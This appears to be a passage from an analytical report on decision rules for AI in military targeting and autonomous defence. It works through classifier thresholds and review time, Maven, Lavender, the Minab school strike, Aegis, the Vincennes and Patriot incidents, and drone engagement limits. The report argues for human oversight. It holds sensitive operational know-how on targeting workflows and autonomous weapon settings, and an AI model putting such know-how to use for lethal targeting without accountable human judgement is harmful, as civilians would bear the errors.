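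A model that runs locally still works when the link fails, but its information goes out of date. The software may still recommend the bridge an hour after the enemy has blown it up, even though the captain can see the wreckage, so it should show how old its information is. It could safely keep monitoring the ford and calculating crossing times, but it should stop changing arrangements that affect other units, because it has no information about what they have done since the link failed.

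Units need to practise this before they depend on it. Lipsky argues that when the Army certifies a unit to work in "degraded" conditions, those conditions should include AI that is faulty or has stopped working. The exercise should also cover the link's return. By then the colonel may have sent the column to a different bridge while the captain was opening the ford, and software that keeps only the latest entry could erase one of those decisions. The captain should report what she changed and why, and the colonel should choose the crossing before the software sends anyone a new timetable.

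## Decision rules in AI-assisted targeting

Targeting has stricter written rules than most staff work because a mistake can kill people whom the law protects. In deliberate targeting, a staff selects and studies a target in advance. In dynamic targeting, the staff finds the target during the operation, and it may soon move. Similar checks apply to both, but a staff may have weeks to study a deliberate target such as a naval base and only minutes to study a dynamic one such as a truck.

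### One target from detection to assessment

At 01:10 on the night of the river crossing, a drone beyond the far bank films a covered truck beside a farmhouse. The truck might be a rocket launcher, which could destroy the bridges and the vehicles queuing for them. A classifier labels it a launcher, with a confidence score of 0.82. The rule at this step is a threshold, and the software displays objects that score above it and drops the rest. The officer who will approve or reject the strike therefore sees the truck on her map, but not the vehicles that scored just below the threshold.

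Before anyone may attack, the staff need positive identification, which US forces have usually defined as reasonable certainty that an object is a lawful military target. For a suspected rocket launcher, fusion software gathers what other sensors have detected nearby, such as a radio signal or the track of an earlier rocket. An analyst then decides whether the evidence is strong enough to identify the object as a launcher. The approving officer typically sees a label, a score, a few images and the analyst's comment. She also needs to know how old each item is, because yesterday's radio signal may have come from a different vehicle.

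The staff next check the no-strike list, a register of protected places such as hospitals, schools and mosques. They may not nominate a listed place for attack unless a commander with the right authority decides that it has lost its protection. Software can compare the truck's coordinates with the whole list at once, and the officer sees a "no conflict" mark, which means only that the list has no entry at that spot. She would see the same mark if a clinic had opened in the farmhouse last month and nobody had recorded it.

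The staff then estimate collateral damage, the harm a strike would do to nearby civilians and civilian property. Rules of engagement often use this estimate to determine which level of command can approve the strike. In this example, the brigade may approve strikes with no expected civilian deaths, and the division decides on the rest. Software can propose a weapon, draw its blast area on the map and count the buildings inside it. A large bomb would reach the farmhouse, while a small guided rocket probably wouldn't. The officer sees a single estimate, although it depends on an assumption about how many people are sleeping in the farmhouse. The law also forbids attacks in which the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Software can help predict the harm, but a person has to judge how much military advantage there is in protecting the bridges.

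Engagement authority determines who decides whether to strike. In British doctrine, a legal adviser tells that person whether the force could lawfully strike, and a policy adviser addresses whether it should, according to War on the Rocks. A lawful strike might still end ceasefire talks or split a coalition. Governments can move the authority up or down the chain of command. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had lowered the level of authorisation needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of target. Lower-level approval saves time, but a brigade has fewer lawyers and imagery specialists than a large headquarters. The approving officer may see the earlier steps on screen as a row of completed checks above a button.

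At 01:31 she approves the guided rocket. Attackers must cancel or suspend a strike if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful, so someone has to keep watching. Software can follow the truck and warn if people walk towards it, but the warning helps only if someone can still stop the strike.

After a strike, staff assess whether it worked and whether it harmed civilians. Software can compare images from before and after and mark a truck as destroyed. But a burnt-out launcher can look much like a burnt-out grain lorry, and a drone can't see who was inside a farmhouse. If developers later use such strikes as examples of correct identification, they will train the next version of the targeting software on any mistakes.

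### A threshold is a decision rule

The threshold at the first step determines how many lawful targets the brigade finds, how many other objects it investigates and how long the officers have to assess each one. In this invented example, sensors around the river track 10,000 objects, of which 100 are lawful targets.

| | Loose setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Lawful targets found | 90 | 70 |
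| Lawful targets missed | 10 | 30 |
| Other objects wrongly flagged | 495 | 99 |
| Total flags | 585 | 169 |
| Share of flags that are right | 15% | 41% |
| Review time at five minutes per flag | about 49 hours | about 14 hours |

The loose setting wrongly flags only 5 per cent of the 9,900 objects that aren't targets, and the strict setting 1 per cent. But most flags are still wrong under both settings, because the other objects outnumber the targets by 99 to 1. The same software would look much better in a trial with 100 targets among 1,000 objects, because the loose setting would wrongly flag 45 of the other 900 and 67 per cent of its flags would be right. An army buying such software should therefore ask how common targets were in the supplier's tests.

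Moving from the strict setting to the loose one finds 20 more targets, but it also produces 396 more false flags and adds nearly 35 hours of review. That may be worthwhile if a flag merely sends a drone for a closer look, since a false one wastes only a little battery. It is much harder to justify if each flag goes straight to an officer who may approve a strike. In either case, flags are right 41 per cent of the time, so they justify further checks but do not amount to positive identification.

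The threshold also affects how long reviewers can spend on each flag. If the brigade uses the loose setting but has only 14 hours of reviewers' time, each flag gets about 86 seconds. Suppose reviewers wrongly approve 10 per cent of false flags when they have five minutes for each, and 20 per cent when they have 86 seconds. The strict setting with full review would then produce about 10 wrongful approvals, and the loose setting with hurried review 99. In both cases, a person approves every strike and the written rules of engagement are the same.

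The commander with engagement authority should set both the software's threshold for flagging targets and the time allowed for review. That commander is in the best position to weigh the risk of missing a launcher against the risk of killing a farmer, provided that technical staff first show what each setting does with local vehicles, weather and terrain. The supplier knows the software but not the operation, and isn't accountable for the strikes. Analysts could pick a threshold that suits their own workload. A higher headquarters should set the lowest threshold allowed, so that a commander who is short of targets or under fire can't go below it alone.

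Doctrine should also specify what happens when flags arrive faster than people can review them. The staff could raise the threshold for flagging a target, bring in more reviewers or leave some flags unexamined, as long as nobody strikes those targets. A minimum review time is a crude safeguard, because a tired officer can let the clock run without looking. A list of required checks, such as recent imagery and a second source, would be harder to satisfy by waiting. Reviewing a tank in an empty field may also take less time than reviewing a building in a town.

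### What the Maven comparison covers

Palantir's Maven Smart System draws on more than 150 data inputs, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises a Bloomberg investigation. The most quoted evidence of its efficiency comes from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Probasco, which found that the corps needed 20 people to perform comparably to the time-critical targeting cell of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, where more than 2,000 support staff had been needed.

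This comparison covers only the rapid targeting of things that may soon move or fire. It doesn't show that an army can fight a war with one per cent of its former targeting staff. The 20 may not include satellite operators, the engineers who maintain the software or the analysts who keep the underlying databases up to date. The comparison also includes no count of mistaken strikes. Kahn and colleagues add that the corps cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. The staff ratio is also about 100, so the two figures may describe much the same gain and shouldn't be multiplied.

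Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, cited figures published in 2024 in which Maven was right about 60 per cent of the time and human analysts 84 per cent. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The software has since changed, so these percentages may not apply to the current version. But they suggest that a small team gained speed partly by accepting labels that needed more checking. An army deciding how many reviewers to keep would need speed and accuracy figures from the same trial.

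### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's use of AI in Gaza has caused the longest dispute over how much checking AI-recommended targets receive. Kahn and colleagues describe two decision-support systems, Gospel and Lavender, which Israeli forces used to generate targeting recommendations and search large databases of suspected combatants. Israeli analysts reportedly found about 50 targets a year before they had the software. With it, they could find up to 100 a day, according to Arab News.

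The enormous increase in daily targets doesn't by itself show that the checks were careless. The time spent on each target and the evidence for it matter more than the daily total. At five minutes each, one person could review 100 targets in a little over eight hours, but finding out who lives in a building takes far longer than five minutes.

The Israeli outlet +972 reported in 2024 that the Israeli army's Lavender system had generated vast lists of people to target, with only cursory human checks. The army rejected this account, described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and denied using AI to identify people as terrorists. Citing a later account from 2024, Kahn and colleagues think the first reports were probably wrong to claim that operators had only seconds to decide on a strike. In their reading, Israel's use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels that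 its commanders accepted under their rules of engagement.

This later account corrects an important detail by placing the main decision with the commander who decided how much uncertainty to accept, rather than the officer checking a name. The correction isn't an exoneration. If commanders accept a lower confidence level, the list grows and contains more people who don't belong on it, even if every analyst works carefully. The original report relied on unnamed intelligence officers, and the army has an obvious interest in denying it. No independent audit of either system appears to be public, so outsiders can't tell how often the recommendations were wrong or how many of the errors people caught.

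### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The Washington Post (2026) reported that by 11 March the US total was 5,500, that Israel had carried out 6,000 strikes on 3,400 targets, and that both forces used Maven. After the first day, US forces averaged about 410 targets a day. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, who led the American campaign, said that AI tools had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. He also said that people "will always make final decisions on what to shoot", Arab News reported.

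War on the Rocks divides the first day by the number of strikes and gets about 86 seconds for each targeting decision. The arithmetic is correct, but the result is the average interval between strikes. It would equal the time per decision only if one person reviewed every target, one after another, that day. Fifty teams working in parallel would have had 72 minutes for each target. Staffs had also studied many of the targets before the war.

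Reviewers' hours per target would be a better measure, but neither Central Command nor the Pentagon has published it. Some evidence suggests the figure was low. According to NDTV, officials told Bloomberg that the order for an overwhelming attack had left less time to finalise targets. They also said that Central Command's civilian-harm team, which helps planners reduce the danger to civilians, had shrunk from ten people to one. At five minutes per target, one person would need about 83 hours to review 1,000 targets, while ten people sharing the work would need a little over eight hours each.

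Urgency is easier to defend for dynamic targets than for pre-planned ones. Laurie Blank, a former special counsel in the Pentagon's legal office, told Bloomberg that rushing to hit pre-planned targets is different from responding to an attack that leaves no time to plan. A launcher may fire before an officer finishes her checks. A strike on a long-established naval base can usually wait a day, although the attackers may lose surprise.

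### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit the compound of the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, has recorded at least 157 people killed, most of them children, and at least 95 wounded. Iranian state media put the death toll at no fewer than 168 children and 14 teachers, according to SAN's *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*.

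Public evidence establishes that the building was a school. It had once belonged to a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Satellite images from 2013 show one compound, while images from 2016 show a fence and a separate entrance. By 2018 the site had brightly painted walls and a football pitch. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* described dozens of online photographs of the pupils. Just Security noted that the IRGC buildings on the same block were a lawful target, so the dispute concerns the school building itself.

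Most of what is known about the American error comes from anonymous officials, because the Pentagon does not appear to have published its inquiry. A US official told Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that a strike had hit the school. In October, advisers to Hegseth planned to withhold the inquiry's report until after the November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

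The anonymous accounts agree on the basic cause. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that officers at Central Command created the strike coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Officials gave The Intercept (2026) a similar explanation. Analysts had noticed changes at the site in 2019, but they recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the whole site as an IRGC facility.

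According to NDTV, The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old satellite imagery that didn't show the school. Imagery of that age would date from about 2019, after the fence, painted walls and pitch had appeared. Either the imagery was older than that, or it was too poor for anyone to recognise a school in it. The published inquiry should include the image.

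In July, CNN reported a more serious allegation. Its sources said that the targeting system carried warnings that some records were out of date, and that senior commanders approved strikes anyway for the sake of "expediency". *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that analysts had updated mobile and higher-threat targets first and left many fixed sites unverified. That order makes sense for finding launchers, since an old location for one is useless, but it is dangerous for buildings because their use can change while their coordinates stay the same.

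If this account is correct, the system had a rule for detecting old records but none to stop people from using them. Commanders could treat the warnings as advice and approve a whole list without considering each place on it. If a stale record had blocked the strike until somebody checked a recent image, the commander would have had to decide about the school in particular.

### What remains unknown about AI at Minab

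The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that no published account shows that an AI system decided to attack the school. The unnamed sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame human error. Former military leaders told the outlet that the compound would have been a deliberate target, probably from a list the US had compiled over decades. Military lawyers scrutinise that list, and human reviewers would have rechecked the targets 24 to 48 hours before the strike.

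Bloomberg's sources described a larger role for software. They said the site had entered Maven with its old classification and come out among the recommended targets for the first day. They also said some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. It remains unclear why they expected this. Palantir replied that others were responsible for the data and for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

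Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, also ran inside Maven. It suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder. This may be compatible with Semafor's account if "suggested" means that the software selected or ranked sites already on the list. Nobody has published records showing whether Claude processed the entry for the school, how highly Maven ranked it, or what the approving officer saw. MARS, one of the databases behind the old intelligence, also uses AI, so "the role of AI" is a vague question unless the inquiry addresses each system separately.

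CNN and Bloomberg also leave different impressions of the warnings. In CNN's account, the system displayed warnings and commanders set them aside. In Bloomberg's, some staff assumed that Maven would warn them about a problem, so seeing no warning may have reassured them. Both could be true, since different people used different databases and screens. Commanders who override warnings need tighter limits on their authority, but staff who rely on a check that doesn't exist need to know exactly what the software does.

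It is also hard to say what would have happened without AI. A staff working by hand from the same database would have seen the same false classification and might also have bombed the school. But it might have handled fewer targets on the first day, and either left the school for later or spent longer on it. The wrong label therefore doesn't prove that AI was irrelevant. Even if AI created no error of its own, it may have contributed by moving a bad record quickly through a large list.

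Other investigators have judged the checks inadequate without resolving these questions. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argued that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions, and called for a ban on targeting decisions that rely solely on AI recommendations. That ban might not have prevented the strike, since people reportedly reviewed and approved the target. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* reported that a UN-backed fact-finding mission later found reasonable grounds to believe that the US had committed war crimes at Minab and in another strike. The mission concluded that the US had not done everything feasible to verify the target.

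### Whether oversight can keep pace

A War on the Rocks article argues that Western forces can't use AI targeting at full speed while keeping their present form of human oversight. Existing reviews depend on people having time to question a recommendation. If the pace rises and the procedure stays the same, reviewers will approve what the AI recommends. The article urges allied governments to agree now on which judgements must stay with people and to redesign the rest of the process. It suggests using AI as a permanent critic that tests each proposed strike against legal, ethical and strategic criteria.

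AI is well suited to challenging proposed targets because it can review hundreds without fatigue, but it needs information independent of the main database. An AI critic using only that database would have identified the Minab site as an IRGC facility, just as the targeting staff did. With access to the 2019 note, recent images and the school's website, it could have found that they contradicted the database. The critic would also produce false alarms, so someone would have to set another threshold for acting on its warnings.

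The argument also assumes too readily that the pace is fixed, since commanders choose how many targets to strike on the first day and can choose fewer. The case for speed is strong when launchers are preparing to fire and much weaker for a fixed site that no one has checked for years. A force could limit each day's deliberate targets to the number its reviewers can properly examine, and exempt targets that pose an immediate danger.

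Others reply that better data and procedures can reduce civilian harm even as targeting gets faster. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of civilian harm cases in Afghanistan. Special operations missions also succeeded more often as their rate of civilian harm fell. This undercuts the idea that every precaution reduces military effectiveness, but it is only a correlation. Better intelligence or easier missions could have improved both rates.

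The Pentagon had begun building such procedures. According to Crootof, its 2022 plan on civilian harm included instructions to use AI to reduce risk, and the department hired about 166 people to carry out the wider programme. Allam reported that the programme called for real-time maps of where civilians were and deeper analysis before attacks, and that the Trump administration ended it in 2025. Current and former officials told her that it would almost certainly have reduced the number of civilians harmed over the following year. No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the Minab site, and the rules didn't require one to. Bloomberg's sources thought a review could have reduced the risk, though a specialist with access only to the main database might also have missed the school.

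Lieutenant General Jeth Rey, who oversees the Army's networks, made a related point about data in general when the service opened a new data centre in April. The U.S. Army's *Army launches data operations center to give warfighters the decisive edge* (2026) quotes him as saying, "We don't have a data problem. We have a data management problem." Minab fits that description because the US already had the analysts' observation that could have saved the school, but the people choosing targets didn't have it.

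Central Command has since added new open sources of data on where civilians are, made dozens of adjustments to Maven and started using AI to check what a building is for, according to 72news.ru's *Военные США изменили работу ИИ после удара по школе в Иране*, a Russian summary of Bloomberg's reporting. Palantir built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and look for anything that would disqualify it. These changes address the known failure, but they could also strengthen the habit of expecting software to find what people missed. Some defence officials privately warn that a repeat remains likely.

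A simpler rule, useful whether or not the new tools work, would bar strikes on a fixed site unless a person had checked its current use within a set period. Only a named commander could make exceptions, one site at a time. If each check took ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take about 167 hours, or a little over eight hours each for 20 analysts. Some sites would take much longer, and a list of several thousand would require a bigger team or an earlier start. But a government that chooses when to begin a war can schedule the checks before the first strikes.

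Better identification would not prevent the many deaths that have other causes. In the Afghan study, half of the incidents didn't come from misidentification. A perfectly accurate map would have shown a school less than 100 yards from a naval base, but a commander who wanted to strike the base would still have had to decide whether to attack it, with which weapon, and at what hour.

Central Command could test its new checks before relying on them. Examiners could add the old military records of buildings that are now schools or clinics to a practice target list, then count how many the software flags and how many the officers approve. They should run the test at the pace of a real first day, with the usual number of reviewers, and repeat it with the software's warnings switched off. Comparing the two runs would show how many of these errors the officers find on their own.

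## Rules set in advance for engagements faster than people can decide

A ship's crew facing an incoming missile can't wait for somebody to check a recent photograph, as a targeting staff can before a strike on a building. When an attack leaves no time to approve each shot, commanders decide beforehand what a defensive system may fire at and when it must stop, and the system applies those limits. Commanders use their judgement to set the limits, change them as the situation changes, and suspend them when they no longer fit.

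### The time budget

Suppose a missile flies towards a ship at 300 metres per second and the ship's radar detects it 9 kilometres away, 30 seconds before it would hit. If the defensive system needs 8 seconds to classify the missile and 12 to launch an interceptor and hit it, a person has 10 seconds to approve or refuse the launch. If ten missiles arrive together and the system can handle them all at once, the person has one second for each.

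In ten seconds an officer can read a label and press a button, but has little time to check the label against another source. The officer could spend the full ten seconds on a single decision to approve all ten shots, but might then miss a friendly aircraft among the missiles.

Earlier detection gives the person much more time to decide. If the radar detects the missiles at 18 kilometres, the warning doubles to 60 seconds and the person's share rises to 40 seconds, or four per missile. Faster missiles reduce that time. A missile flying at 900 metres per second and detected at 9 kilometres arrives in 10 seconds, but the system needs 20 seconds even without a person. Removing the person wouldn't save that ship, which needs a quicker system or a sensor further out.

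### Limits for the gun at the bridge

The gun that guards the brigade's bridge against drones could have these invented limits:

| Limit | Setting | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Within 2 km of the bridge, excluding the village | Keeps shells off houses |
| Duration | 04:30 to 07:00 | Ends automatic fire after the crossing |
| Target type | Small drones that send no friendly reply | Protects the brigade's own drones |
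| Speed and height | 10 to 60 metres per second, below 300 metres | Excludes jets and most birds |
| Stopping conditions | 20 bursts fired, contact with the operator lost, or a friendly aircraft reports gunfire | Makes a person look before a mistake repeats itself |

Air defenders also work under a weapons control status, a standing order for all the guns and missiles in an area. Under "weapons free", crews may fire at anything they haven't identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight", they may fire only at what they have identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold", only in self-defence or on a specific order.

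These limits still leave gaps. The speed and height limits wouldn't exclude a friendly helicopter flying at 50 metres per second, 100 metres above the ground. If the helicopter's identification equipment failed, the gun might misclassify it as a drone. The colonel could close this gap by ordering weapons hold whenever a helicopter is due. Anyone on the gun crew should be able to stop the gun or narrow its limits, but only the colonel should be able to widen them. A needless halt can also lead to deaths, so the crew should report any halt at once.

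The American Mind's *Machines Under Command* proposes that autonomous weapons operate under the same weapons control statuses as human crews, with the commander who sets the status responsible for the consequences, as now. This makes it clear who is in charge, but a status gives a machine less guidance than it gives a crew. Under weapons tight, soldiers can use anything they know to identify an aircraft, including a passing remark that a medical helicopter was coming. A machine can use only its sensors and the data people have given it, so the commander would have to add detailed limits like those in the table.

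The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) already requires weapons to complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or request more input from its operator.

A commander can set limits only on what the system can measure. The advocacy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls for certification before the military awards a contract, and argues that the conditions for meaningful oversight are largely fixed once a system enters service. This is true of the sensors and the classifier, since no order can make a gun spare medical drones if it can't recognise them. But crews can still change a great deal after delivery, as they can with the Navy's Aegis system.

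### Aegis and its doctrine statements

Aegis combines a warship's radar, computers and missiles. The US Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021) describes it as a complete weapon system, "from detection to kill", with a radar that can track more than 100 targets. Crews program Aegis with rules called doctrine statements.

In *Trust in the Machine*, a paper for the US Naval War College, Montgomery (2019) explains that these statements have an if-then form. The "if" part can refer to an object's position, height, course, speed and identity, its reply to an electronic identification signal, and whether it is in the air, on the surface or underwater. Before a deployment, the crew study the likely threats in the region and write statements to match. They should rewrite the statements when the ship moves to another region.

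A doctrine statement in Aegis is a decision rule that the system applies exactly as written, unlike the doctrine in a field manual. Suppose one statement is to engage fast, low objects approaching from the north, and another is to hold fire inside a civilian air corridor. If a missile that fits the first statement flies down the corridor, whether Aegis fires depends on which statement takes priority, and the crew need to settle that before the missile appears.

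*MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a Navy specification for combat-system manuals, distinguishes manual, semi-automatic and automatic operation. In broad terms, sailors direct each step in manual operation, while in semi-automatic operation the system prepares an engagement and waits for permission. In automatic operation, the system fires when the conditions are met, while people watch and can stop it. The Navy's Ship Self-Defense System similarly either shows operators a recommended engagement or, in automatic mode, fires, jams or launches decoys itself, according to the training text *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*.

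Operators write and load the Aegis statements, but the captain has the authority to fire. The officers Montgomery interviewed thought that a person, specifically the captain, should always decide whether to use lethal force, although captains may delegate some duties to a tactical action officer. Loading a statement isn't enough to launch a missile, because the ship also has a keyed Fire Inhibit Switch that disables its missile launchers. Aegis can run with a person on the loop, but Montgomery found that the Navy deliberately keeps one in the loop before each engagement.

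Part of the reason is distrust. Crews don't fully understand how the statements interact, and know that coastlines and weather can make the radar show false objects or miss real ones. Montgomery thinks this caution is becoming dangerous. In her fictional example, an American destroyer sails past a Chinese-held reef with its launchers locked for a peacetime mission. Missiles approach at three times the speed of sound, the alarm gives the crew less than five seconds to respond, and the ship is hit.

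The story illustrates well how little time the captain would have to decide, though it can't show how likely such an attack is. The captain also doesn't have to choose between approving every shot and approving none. No airliner flies at three times the speed of sound, so a statement limited to objects that fast could allow automatic fire with little danger to civilian flights, while the captain kept approving every shot at slower aircraft. A missile launched at a false radar contact might still look to the Chinese like an attack, a danger Montgomery raises.

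Limits set in advance work best when nothing that should be protected behaves like the target. On 3 July 1988, an American crew faced an aircraft whose behaviour fitted both an airliner and an attacker.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

The Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz in 1988, killing all of the roughly 290 people on board. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) used the ship's data tapes, which recorded the radar's measurements and the information held in the operators' consoles.

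The crew of Vincennes had reasons to expect an attack. After a mistaken attack on another American ship, USS Stark, in 1987, revised rules of engagement stressed that captains didn't have to wait for an enemy to shoot first. Iran had recently moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, an airfield that airliners also used, and intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday. Iranian gunboats had fired on the ship's helicopter that morning, and Vincennes was fighting gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, 27 minutes late.

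Aegis detected the airliner at 47 nautical miles. It was climbing normally inside a civilian air corridor and sending a civilian identification code. But an operator also briefly picked up a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14s. His equipment didn't follow the airliner automatically, and he had left it pointed at the airfield, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. He announced an F-14. One officer suggested it might be a commercial aircraft, but nobody else in the ship's combat centre questioned the identification.

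Captain Will Rogers told his superiors that he would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away. At 20 miles he held off, because the ship had detected no fighter radar from the aircraft. The ship kept broadcasting warnings and got no answer. Then, when the aircraft was between 15 and 12 miles away, a sailor who coordinated the air picture began reporting that it was descending, although his console would have shown it climbing. The captain's principal air-defence adviser passed this on without checking his own console. Rogers's large screens couldn't show height in real time. Rogers decided to fire 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent, and two missiles hit the airliner as it climbed through 13,500 feet.

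Navy medical specialists suggested "scenario fulfillment" as one explanation, in which a person under stress who is already sure an aircraft is hostile may reject data that doesn't fit. Aegis had worked as designed. It was never meant to identify types of aircraft, which the Navy left to people.

The two senior officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about the false reports of a descent. General George Crist, head of Central Command, thought the last of them might have been pivotal, in which case accurate reporting might have saved the airliner. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, thought the reports were unlikely to have determined the decision to fire, because an unidentified aircraft that flew straight at the ship and ignored warnings would have seemed a threat at any height. If Crowe was right, the main problem was how little evidence the crew needed before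 treating an aircraft as an attacker, and better displays alone wouldn't prevent a repeat.

Rogers had about four minutes after he learned of the aircraft and, by Crist's estimate, less than one for the final decision. He may have had slightly longer than he thought. According to intelligence given to the ship, an F-14 would have to come within two miles to drop bombs, and at the airliner's speed, flying from nine miles to two would have taken just over a minute. But waiting would have been risky, because Iran also had missiles that an aircraft could launch from 13 miles, and Rogers was running out of time to use his own.

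Crowe recommended that senior air-defence officers confirm critical reports, such as a change in height, and that the captain's adviser no longer double as a radio operator. He also recommended that crews working near airliners follow a more formal process for designating targets, and that the Navy consider showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Crist suggested a programme to study the effects of stress on crews. The defence secretary approved the recommendations, as amended by the reviewers, and sent them to the Navy for action.

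Aegis in automatic mode might not have done better than the crew of the USS Vincennes. A rule that allowed it to fire only on descending aircraft would have spared Iran Air Flight 655, because the radar correctly showed the plane climbing. But under a rule covering any unidentified aircraft that approached from Bandar Abbas without answering warnings, the system could have fired at 20 miles, when Captain Rogers chose to wait.

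### The Patriot losses of 2003

Patriot is the US Army's ground-based air and missile defence system. During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down one American and one British fighter, killing three aircrew, according to Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths*. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the defence secretary, investigated these losses and a third incident, in which an American aircraft fired on a Patriot battery.

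The Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, with eight confirmed successes and one probable. But they also misclassified one friendly aircraft as a ballistic missile and another as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar signals. The system itself produced the wrong labels and the procedures encouraged crews to believe them, whereas the Vincennes crew misreported correct data.

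The board found several causes but said that the surviving data were often too limited to show exactly what had failed. The electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Batteries received little information from other radars and command posts, so a crew could be "very much alone". The operating procedure was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software. That approach suited the heavy missile attacks the Army had prepared for, but in Iraq the nine missiles came amid about 41,000 coalition flights.

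Rare targets cause the same problem here as with the targeting software's flags. If the system had mistaken just one flight in 1,000 for a missile, it would have produced 41 false warnings alongside the nine real ones, and only 18 per cent of its warnings would have been right. The actual error rate must have been far lower, but the board estimated that the batteries could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very rare error could kill somebody.

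Some crews had reason to doubt their screens during the war. Montgomery quotes a reporter travelling with one battery who described operators wondering whether the missiles they saw were real. In the third incident, an F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft, and another pilot later expressed relief that the radar could no longer target them.

After the American fighter was shot down, Patriot crews were told not to use fully automatic modes. The Defense Science Board recommended a procedure that would give operators more oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also called for repairs to the identification system, safe corridors for returning aircraft and better links between air defences.

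More operator control slows firing, and the board expected future wars to involve missiles and aircraft together. A battery could therefore use different settings for different conditions. It might allow automatic fire during a mass missile attack after friendly aircraft had left the area, and require approval for each shot when many friendly aircraft were nearby. Commanders would need to agree beforehand who orders a change of setting, and pilots would need to know about the change.

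### Counter-drone defence

Drones are much slower than missiles, so a person often has time to assess one. A drone flying at 30 metres per second and detected 3 kilometres from the bridge takes 100 seconds to arrive. If the gun needs 8 seconds to classify it and 12 to hit it, a person has 80 seconds to decide. With 20 drones arriving together, the person has four seconds for each. Most of the time pressure comes from the number of drones, so the brigade could approve shots individually and switch to automatic fire only when, say, more than five drones approach at once.

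Small drones are also harder to tell apart from things that deserve protection. Few things look like a supersonic missile on radar, but an enemy drone may be the same model as the brigade's own. The gun's limits could require jamming before gunfire, since a jammed friendly drone may survive. But jamming could also disrupt other friendly drones nearby, and it won't stop a drone that no longer needs a radio link.

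The Pentagon's current priority is getting these defences to troops sooner. ExecutiveGov reported that Hegseth told commanders, in a memo signed on 28 September 2026, to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using a counter-drone system. The memo sets a target of 10 days for legal reviews of weapons and allows interim approvals when tests suggest the risk is low or manageable. It does not change the rules on operational use. Guidance issued in January had already given commanders at US installations wider authority to detect, assess and respond to drones.

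Weighing delay as a risk is sensible, but the memo's limit on repeat safety reviews needs care. A service may repeat a review for the same system and use only if a material change creates new risk. The Patriot losses suggest that a change in the surroundings should count as a material change. A system that is safe over an empty training range may be dangerous beside an airport, even if its software is the same. Reviewers should therefore compare the number of friendly and civilian aircraft at the new site with the number in the original tests.

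### Drones that finish the attack alone

Some attack drones finish their approach alone after jamming cuts their link to the operator. A former Pentagon official wrote in War on the Rocks that the war in Ukraine had shown that jamming of remotely piloted systems makes AI-enabled weapons necessary.

Self-guided weapons aren't new. *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* points to thousands of air-to-air missiles that home in on their targets, and to the Javelin anti-tank missile, which guides itself after launch. A drone that keeps following the truck its operator chose is similar in principle, but if it loses the truck and picks another, it is making a new targeting decision.

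If jamming cuts the link to a drone 500 metres from the truck it is attacking, and the drone flies at 25 metres per second, nobody can intervene for the last 20 seconds. In that time, people might climb out of the truck or an ambulance might stop beside it. The operator should therefore assess the truck and its surroundings before the drone enters the jammed area. Limits set in advance could cap the distance the drone flies unsupervised and forbid it to choose another target.

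Under the US directive, a weapon that can't stay within its limits must end the engagement or ask the operator. If jamming blocks contact with the operator, a drone that loses track of its target truck should abandon the attack. Its designers and operators also have to decide where it comes down, since its warhead can still kill someone.

### One supervisor, many drones

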